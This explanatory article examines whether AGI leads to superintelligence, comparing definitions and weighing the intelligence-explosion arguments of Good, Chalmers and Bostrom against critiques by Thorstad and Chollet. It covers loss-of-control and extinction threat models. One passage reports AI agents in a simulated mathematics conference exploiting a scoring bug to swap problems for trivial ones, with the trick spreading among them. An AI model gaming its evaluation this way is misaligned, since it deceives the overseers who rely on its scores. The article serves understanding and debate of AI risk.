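# Does AGI Lead to Superintelligence, and Are Doomsday Conclusions Premature?

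## What the question means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work a capable person can do. Superintelligence, or ASI, means a system that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all of that work. Both ideas predate today's AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. Superintelligence remains hypothetical, as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* noted in September 2026. There is no such agreement about AGI, which some technology executives say is already here and some researchers think is decades away.

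Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do any mental work a person can do, and superintelligence is a machine that does it far better. The question is whether the first leads to the second, and how soon. Some people who think it will, and quickly, also hold that building superintelligence will almost certainly kill humanity or permanently disempower it, which is the doomsday conclusion. People disagree about that conclusion partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they use the same words for different machines.

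### What counts as AGI

Some definitions of AGI are based on paid work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of referring to something countable, but it leaves out abilities that have no clear price. It can also lead people to confuse what a system can do with what the law or its customers allow it to do. Revenue is an even worse measure of intelligence, since the iPhone earns billions and is not intelligent.

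*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. It grades a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. To qualify for a level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks are optional.

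Morris and colleagues think many older definitions of AGI fit the Competent level best, but they place the definition in OpenAI's Charter two levels higher, at Virtuoso. So two people can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they use different but respectable definitions. The person with the higher bar will also see less distance between AGI and superintelligence.

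The ladder also has weaknesses. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme has five levels of skill above zero but only two of breadth, "narrow" and "general". They want five levels of breadth as well. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that empirical grounding is still lacking and proposes a list of human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

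*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a test of that kind. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results by working out which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the theory, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and gave each a weight of 10%. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Models have advanced since then, but the separate scores are still useful because they show weaknesses that the total can hide. Hendrycks and colleagues point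 out that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, because it cannot store new long-term memories.

Two 2026 papers reject human ability altogether as the standard for AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that people differ so much in schooling, culture and tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that human minds are not general either, and favours measuring how fast a system learns new tasks. These are good reasons to distrust anyone who names the exact day AGI arrived. They have less bearing on the practical question, because a machine that could take over most office work would matter a great deal whether or not human intelligence is general.

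### What counts as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and the fields he named were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

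A chess program is far better than the best people, but only at chess, so it is superhuman at one task and not superintelligent. Definitions also differ on how far a system must surpass people. Bostrom's requires it to be "much" better, while on the ladder of Morris and colleagues, a general system counts as ASI if it outperforms all humans by any margin. Others set a higher bar than Bostrom. Under a Google DeepMind analysis, as described in Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a system must consistently beat whole teams of specialists in almost every field. Max Tegmark of MIT gave CBS News the example of a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. The gap between "slightly better than the best individual" and "better than everyone combined" could be large, so a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive means little unless the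 forecaster says which definition it uses.

In autumn 2026 "superintelligence" also acquired an unrelated use, as a name for AI of any kind, including software as simple as a spam filter. Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk took up the phrase on their companies' earnings calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*.

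### One machine, several answers

A hypothetical system called Quill shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of definition. In 2030, Quill performs about as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks that fit into one sitting, such as drafting contracts, writing software and learning an unfamiliar card game from the rules. By 2033, it does nearly all such tasks far better than the best people, and companies have learned to divide most paid work into tasks of this kind. But it still forgets everything when a sitting ends, so it cannot learn a job over months or pursue a line of research for years. In 2035, its engineers give it a lasting memory at least as good as a person's and change nothing else.

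On a fair reading of Bostrom's definition, Quill becomes a superintelligence in 2035, because before then it cannot remember the previous day and so fails in too many fields. The date at which it becomes an AGI depends on the definition used. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists many definitions, including the one in the last row of the table, on which an AGI "can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans".

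| Definition of AGI | Quill becomes an AGI in | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues | 2030 | 5 |
| Charter of OpenAI | 2033 | 2 |
| Human-ability profile of Hendrycks and colleagues | 2035 | 0 |
| Better than the smartest humans at everything | 2035 | 0 |

Every row describes the same machine with the same history. Someone arguing that AGI leads straight to superintelligence could use the bottom half of the table, and an opponent could use the top half. Varying the definition of superintelligence as well gives stranger results. By 2033 Quill outperforms every human at most cognitive tasks, which arguably makes it an ASI on the ladder of Morris and colleagues, two years before it is an AGI by the test of Hendrycks and colleagues.

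After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man specified a definition or a test. Without one, a reader cannot tell from their statements how far away superintelligence is.

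### Two meanings of "first"

"AGI comes first, then superintelligence" can describe two quite different futures.

In one scenario, engineers build AGI, a machine about as good as an ordinary skilled person at everything, and then need years of further work to build something far beyond people. During those years, governments and researchers live alongside human-level machines and can study them, write laws for them and find out whether anyone can control them.

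In the other future, machines overtake people at one task after another, and generality arrives last. A system counts as AGI once its weakest ability reaches the human level, and by then most of its other abilities have long been above that level. AGI still comes before superintelligence, but only shortly before, so there is no period in which people live with merely human-level machines.

Progress so far looks more like the uneven path. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman in their narrow fields, but put the chatbots of the day at the lowest level of general ability. Chatbots have since become much more capable, but their abilities are still uneven. A system can meet the definition of Competent AGI despite such unevenness, since it may be superhuman at some tasks and middling at most of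 the others.

Superintelligence need not arrive the moment the last gap closes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. If Quill's new memory had been only as good as a person's and its work had depended heavily on memory, Quill might have been no better than an ordinary colleague at much of that work for years. Being brilliant at mathematics also doesn't obviously improve general wisdom, which is on Bostrom's list and which nobody knows how to test well.

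However, AI research itself may need only some of the human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "Recursive AI" that could carry out all of AI research and development without people, and which might appear before or after AGI. If it appeared before, AI systems would be building their own successors while people still disagreed about whether those systems were general. This is the modern form of Good's argument that smarter machines build smarter machines.

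### From AGI to extinction in four claims

The doomsday argument, in its usual form, is a chain:

1. People build AGI.
2. Superintelligence comes with it or soon after.
3. The superintelligence acts against human interests, and people cannot stop it.
4. The result is human extinction, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again decide their own future.

Each claim assumes the earlier ones, so the probability that all of them are true can be no higher than that of the least probable claim. A person can also accept any one claim and reject the next without contradiction. In public argument, people tend to conflate the beliefs that superintelligence is possible, that it would follow AGI soon, and that it would almost certainly be fatal. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

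Doubts about the first claim are mostly about when AGI will arrive. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that present systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects it to take years, if not decades, before AI comprehensively matches them. Neither view implies that AGI is impossible. Someone who expects AGI soon can still doubt the second claim. The Google DeepMind analysis that Mediafax summarises describes progress as a continuum with no single threshold, and allows for a gradual transition to superintelligence, slowed by shortages of good data and the cost of infrastructure.

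The third claim has two parts, and either could be false. A superintelligence might do what its developers intend, or it might not but people might still be able to switch it off. Even if the claim is false, the outcome could be bad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that the companies can control what they are building. If they did, he wrote in a post that CBS News quoted, the outcome would be an extreme concentration of power in "a tiny handful of people".

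The fourth claim goes further than many worried people do. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of AI over the next few decades at "way above 50%", but only if an unfettered race continues, and losing control does not necessarily mean extinction. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, did estimate the risk of extinction, giving a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. That is an alarming number from someone inside the industry, but it is far below "almost certainly", so he has not asserted the doomsday conclusion as defined here.

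### What "premature" asserts

Calling the doomsday conclusion premature means that the evidence does not yet support it, not that it is false. A doctor who thinks it is premature to diagnose cancer from one blurred scan is not saying that the patient is healthy, and she will probably order another scan.

Someone can therefore call doomsday conclusions premature and still be quite afraid. They can think Hubinger's 10% is about right and want governments to act on it immediately, while holding that nobody is justified in saying "almost certainly". Other confident claims can be premature too. When Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, announced that "superintelligence is arriving", Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* replied that this was an executive's assessment, not proof. A claim that superintelligence will certainly be safe would also need evidence.

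Whether doomsday conclusions are premature also depends on when the question is asked. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, called the theses of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* speculative, partly on the ground that no AI architecture showed a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. That argument was based on the technology of 2025, so it needs checking against what AI systems now do in AI research. It could fail now even if it was correct then.

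People who fear the worst can reasonably object that only the disaster itself would settle the fourth claim, and by then the evidence would be useless. It is therefore unfair to demand proof of extinction before taking the idea seriously. Critics can still ask for evidence on the earlier claims, where observation is possible, such as how fast AI systems improve the research that produces them or how often they act outside the limits their developers set. In turn, anyone who calls the conclusion premature should say which claim they doubt and what evidence would change their mind.

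## I. J. Good's argument that smarter machines build smarter machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few lines of a long paper. Good (1966), usually dated to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

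The worry about smarter machines is older than Good's paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Good had a first version of the explosion argument by 1959. But he began his paper's abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

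Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on several assumptions. He treats intelligence as one quantity that people and machines have more or less of. He assumes that a machine with more of it will be a better designer by a large enough margin. If one machine improves on its designer by 10%, the next by 1% and the next by 0.1%, each is smarter than the last, but there is no explosion. Somebody also has to supply the chips and electricity, and either the machine or its owners must want a successor.

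Good's argument also has a gap at the start. His ultraintelligent machine already far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, which makes it a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. The argument therefore begins with a superintelligence and concludes that it would build even more intelligent machines. It doesn't explain the disputed step of how a machine about as capable as a person would become far more capable.

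### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap and broke the argument into premises that people could attack separately. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His "AI" is therefore close to AGI, and his "AI++" is superintelligence with a very high bar. The argument then goes:

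1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after there will be AI++.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A forecast of AGI in 2090 and superintelligence in 2130 is consistent with his argument. He chose long periods so that the conclusion would be hard to dismiss, but this also means that anyone who cites him to support a jump lasting months needs further evidence.

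Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would not really think or understand. Chalmers sets that objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. This is reasonable here, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would change the world whether or not it really thought or understood.

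The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that it isn't extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Developers use machine learning to make today's leading systems, so developments since 2010 have strengthened Chalmers's case on this point. A critic can still argue that the method will stop being extendible at about the level where it first produces AGI. Chalmers considers this implausible in advance, though he doesn't rule it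 out.

The third premise is Good's argument itself. It depends on the claim, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail is that the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. In that case, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

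Chalmers offers weak support for the claim that the gains won't shrink. He points to Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't even connect intelligence with design.

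Chalmers has a better answer to people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. The argument works for any ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. Programming might be one, in which case it could explode by itself. Other abilities would follow only as far as they depend on programming or as far as good programmers can build systems that have them. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability would follow than that happiness would. An explosion could also start before a machine is general, or even below the human level, as long as the machine is good enough at the ability that drives the explosion.

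All three premises carry the clause "absent defeaters". In the paper, a defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument complained, in an article for the think tank IEET, that the clause means absent anything that may get in the way, which would make the argument trivial. The paper's definition is narrower than that. It excludes diminishing returns, for example, because they would mean that the ability was missing. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or the AI+ might see that creating a successor was not in its own interest. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government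 would not prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

### Bostrom's relation between effort and difficulty

Counting generations does not tell anyone how long they take. Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed a relation that includes time:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of such effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists Bostrom's three speeds for going from human-level intelligence to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

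In Bostrom's accelerating case, a human team doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months with constant effort. This requires recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, to halve each time intelligence doubles. The system then joins the work, at first contributing as much effort as the team, and its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence. If *I* is intelligence and starts at 1, total effort is proportional to 1 + *I* and recalcitrance to 1/*I*, so the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*(1 + *I*). The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second less than five and the third less than three. Just before month 18 the system reaches a thousand times its starting intelligence, and at month 18 the formula gives infinity. A real machine could follow this curve for a while, but not that far.

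Improvement slows if recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, even when the system does all the design work and its effort is again proportional to its intelligence. A system twice as smart then puts twice the effort into a problem four times as difficult. The rate of improvement is proportional to 1/*I*, and each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. If the first takes 18 months, the fourth takes 96 years.

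| Intelligence compared with the start | Time if recalcitrance falls | Time if it is constant | Time if it rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 3 years | 7.5 years |
| 8 times | 15 months | 4.5 years | 31.5 years |
| 16 times | 16 months | 6 years | 127.5 years |

In the last column, smarter machines build smarter machines for more than a century, as Good described, but nobody would call it an explosion. Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the most prominent doomsday book, treats Good's claim as a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. Economists have since built growth models around a measurable version of that quantity, the returns to research.

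Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first three are that engineers could quickly tidy up the first simulated brain, let a system read far more, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad grants these but thinks each would soon run out. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* had already objected that such gains happen only once. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might be enough and that a system's general reasoning might become good enough to take over its own improvement. Thorstad says these two only restate the hope that recalcitrance will be low.

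He also disputes the assumption behind the accelerating column. Bostrom based the 18-month doubling on advances in software and on Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips holding twice as many transistors about every two years. But chipmakers needed eighteen times as much research effort to achieve each doubling in 2014 as in 1971. That looks like rising recalcitrance, and I think it is the most damaging objection anyone has raised to Bostrom's numbers.

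### Reasons that need no self-improvement

Even if recalcitrance does rise and Good's loop never starts, machines could still surpass people by other means. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Engineers can do things with a digital mind that they can't do with a human one. They can run it faster, give it a larger working memory and move it to better hardware. They can also copy it with everything it has learned, and pass what one copy learns to the others.

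Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better for the same money, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these trends increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. If that lasted ten years, developers could run ten billion AI systems for every one running today. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall about fourfold a year, so that a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. These figures are extrapolations, and the three exponential trends may not all continue for that long.

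More copies of an AGI are not the same as a smarter mind. A million average physicists might never produce general relativity. Whether a million cooperating AGIs would count as a superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes organizations, while Genewein and colleagues allow a collective to qualify. The distinction may matter less in practice, because a workforce that doubles overnight, never sleeps and shares its memories would be very unlike any human company.

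There is also no known reason for progress to stop at the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, suggests that human abilities may cover only a small part of the possible range, so a steadily improving machine would pass through the human part quickly, as chess and Go programs did. This is a good argument against a ceiling at exactly the human level, but it doesn't show how difficult further progress would be.

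### Could progress slow near the human level anyway?

The human level might matter because AI development depends on humans. Developers train systems largely on human writing, and human researchers decide how to improve them. A system that learns by imitating people may end up about as good as the people it imitates. Researchers may also struggle to improve a machine once they can no longer tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

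Genewein and colleagues take seriously a version of this, which they call the "abstraction barrier". They imagine training a modern system on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the system would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. Current systems may likewise lack the concepts needed for whatever physics comes next, and might recombine human ideas very quickly without ever producing a fundamentally new one.

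The suggestion is weaker than it first appears. A system that imitates thousands of specialists can combine knowledge that no single person has, so even pure imitation needn't stop at the level of an individual. Where software can check answers, as in programming and formal mathematics, developers can also go beyond imitation by letting a system try many answers and training it on the ones that work. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of new mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many with proofs that a computer can verify.

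Many abilities have no such check. No program can check whether a political judgement was wise, and a medical theory may take years to test. So a slowdown near the human level is quite plausible in some fields and already looks unlikely in others. The result would be a machine far better than anyone at mathematics but only as good as a sensible adult at judging people. It would not yet be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

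### Thorstad's objections, and the replies

Thorstad denies that machines' self-improvement will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, though he does not deny that they might reach human level or help to improve themselves. He thinks that such acceleration would be extraordinary, so its advocates need extraordinary evidence. He gives the example of a famous 1960 model that projected world population growth forward and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Population grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth later slowed. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

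His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s less than one. Using machines as researchers doesn't help, he says, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

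Genewein and colleagues reply that machines change the supply of researchers. Chipmakers took decades to increase their research effort eighteenfold, whereas a company with a working artificial researcher could start about twenty copies within hours by taking computing power away from other jobs. That is a strong point about speed, but it does not settle the matter, because researchers who make forty years of discoveries in one year also use up forty years' worth of easy discoveries. The outcome depends on whether the machines' output of discoveries grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ones, and nobody can work that out by reasoning alone.

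Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks limit how much research can speed up. If a process has ten equal parts and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster, because the tenth part takes just as long as before. In AI research, the slow part might be running a large experiment or building a chip factory. The best reply is that a tenfold speedup would still turn a decade of research into a year, which many people would call an explosion. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that better researchers might need fewer experiments, which could shrink the slow part, but they accept that digital researchers would still have to wait for results. A bottleneck of this kind rules out the fastest scenarios, in which the whole explosion happens over a weekend.

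Another objection is that hardware faces physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the heat they give off is becoming dangerous to the chips, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but sees little reason to think that human brains are near them. Chalmers has the stronger argument about superintelligence, because a limit far above the human level would stop the growth only after machines had passed us.

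Thorstad's last growth objection is that ability grows more slowly than the inputs to it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In every field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but it would be absurd to say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

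However, whether progress counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly another on which it doesn't. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also weakens forecasts made by plotting "intelligence" on a chart and extending the line. Both sides would do better to argue about what machines will be able to do. Thorstad's practical point holds on any scale, because someone still has to pay for the computing power if each further step needs ten times as much as the last.

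### Chollet's objection: no mind is intelligent by itself

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more basic criticism in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its environment, because a mind develops in a particular body and culture and is good at the problems they present. Much of what people can do is stored outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions, and a gifted child who grew up without these would not reinvent them. On this view, civilization as a whole improves itself, at its own pace, and a single brain could not become more and more powerful by redesigning itself in isolation.

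Chollet is right that Good's account leaves out nearly everything around the machine. But an AI system starts with much of humanity's written knowledge and can use existing software. It can also improve its surroundings. Genewein and colleagues describe a "memetic" form of self-improvement, in which AI systems produce tools, proofs and notes that later systems use, much as each human generation inherits the textbooks of the last. A large population of such systems would have something like a culture, and it could change faster than ours. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger against a single isolated machine than against a company running a million copies, although even those copies would have to wait for the results of physical experiments when testing a drug or a theory.

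### Four routes in "From AGI to ASI"

The Google DeepMind report doesn't rely only on Good's loop. Genewein and colleagues start from AGI at the level of the median human and set a very high bar for superintelligence. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do the work perhaps ten times faster. They then describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once.

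The simplest route from AGI to superintelligence is to scale up what already exists, with more computing power, larger models and more data. Nobody knows whether this would keep producing new abilities or only smaller and smaller gains. A second route is a change of paradigm, such as a new architecture or a much more efficient way of learning, which by its nature nobody can forecast. A third is to combine many AGIs into an organization or a market that achieves more than any of its members, as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. Researchers don't understand well how such groups behave. The fourth is recursive improvement, which has no historical precedent to fit a model to. Genewein and colleagues say that it could explode, fizzle out fairly quickly or do anything in between.

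They also list seven sources of friction, including the abstraction barrier and the growing difficulty of research. Developers might run out of good training data, and the supply of high-quality human text could be exhausted later this decade, though simulations and AI-generated data may replace it. The money, energy and chips needed might grow faster than the returns. Current neural network training methods might also be insufficient if problems such as hallucination need a different approach.

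The sixth, which is less familiar, is that developers need a way to score a system in order to improve it, and nobody knows how to score general intelligence above the human level. If the score is faulty, a powerful system will find the fault. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. Self-improvement under those conditions would produce systems that were better at getting high scores but not necessarily more intelligent. This is a serious problem for Good's argument, because he assumed that a designer would know which machine was better.

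The seventh is deliberate slowdown, whether through regulation, public anger or a decision by the developers. Chalmers called this kind of obstacle a motivational defeater. Genewein and colleagues think competition between countries and companies might override it.

They do not say how much any of the seven will matter. For each, they name something that might counteract it, and they treat the balance as an open research question. They conclude that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", which is cautious language from a laboratory trying to build AGI.

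### Possible, likely or nearly certain?

Good's argument and its successors make a strong case that superintelligence is possible. The human brain is a physical object with a limited size and speed, and none of the critics discussed here gives a reason to think it couldn't be greatly surpassed. Thorstad explicitly declines to call even an intelligence explosion physically impossible.

Whether superintelligence is likely to follow AGI depends on how much time we allow. Over many decades, with no war or ban, it seems more likely than not, because there are several routes to it and a critic has to rule out all of them. Thorstad's objections don't, since he says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and a machine could be much smarter than the best human brains without being a thousand times smarter. His objections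 are much stronger against the claim that the change will take months. That claim requires recalcitrance to stay low through many rounds of improvement, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has shown that it will.

Chalmers's argument does not make its conclusion nearly certain. A person who gives each of his premises a 90% chance, and an 80% chance that no defeater intervenes, should give the conclusion about 58%. Chalmers asks only that people take the possibility seriously. Good was more confident, and he has already been wrong once. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The argument also doesn't show whether such a machine would kill anyone, because no premise concerns what the machine would want. Good addressed that in his remark about docility, which he offered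 as a condition rather than a prediction.

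## Chess and Go programs

Chess and Go programs have gone from beginner level to better than anyone alive. How long this took depends heavily on where the count starts. The climb from beginner to champion took decades in both games, but in Go, a program beat one of the best players in the world only five months after first beating a professional in an even match.

### Chess: about fifty years

Elo chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner through about 2200 for a professional to 2882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The first complete chess program, from 1957, seems to have played at about 800, so computers entered the human range almost as soon as they could play a full game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One match doesn't prove that the winner is the stronger player overall, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020),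 by AI Impacts, a group that researches the pace of AI progress, dates superhuman play to 2006, when a Swedish rating list put the program Rybka at 2902 and the top human rating was Kasparov's 2851. By that measure, chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, though the 1957 rating comes from a book that gives no source for it.

Programs kept improving, and the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 3529 in 2019 to 3558 in July 2020, 676 points above Carlsen's record. Taken literally, that gap means odds of about 49 to 1 in the program's favor against the highest-rated human player in history. The figure is only a rough guide, because the programs on the list mostly play each other rather than people.

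Chess programs kept improving at nearly the same rate after they reached the level of the best humans, without stalling or taking off. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish rating list began in 1984 with a program rated 1631. The top rating then rose by about 58 points a year until 2006, and by about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020.

### Go: slow, then very fast

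Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. By 1987 programs could beat human beginners, and by 2011 one called Zen was stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, said he could still beat it. In March 2016 he played an improved version in Seoul and lost by four games to one (Fast Company Middle East, 2026).

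AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses this result to date superhuman Go to 2017. Three games against Ke Jie are weak evidence, but even if the May version would have won only slightly more than 11% of its games against him, the October version should have won more than half. By Grace's dates, Go programs took over 30 years to improve from beginner to superhuman level.

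DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), says in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's victory came a decade before many experts had thought possible. Low investment may partly explain the surprise. Nobody had much commercial reason to build a strong Go program before DeepMind tried, and with more investment, programs might have reached professional level earlier and passed through it more slowly. Companies are already spending enormous sums on general AI, so sudden investment is less likely to cause a jump there, though a new method still could.

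### Learning without human games

The first AlphaGo began by imitating the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how this kind of training works in KataGo, an open-source Go program.

KataGo has a neural network that gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, the program uses both to search through likely continuations, and the search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the move the search chose and its estimate is closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of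 games.

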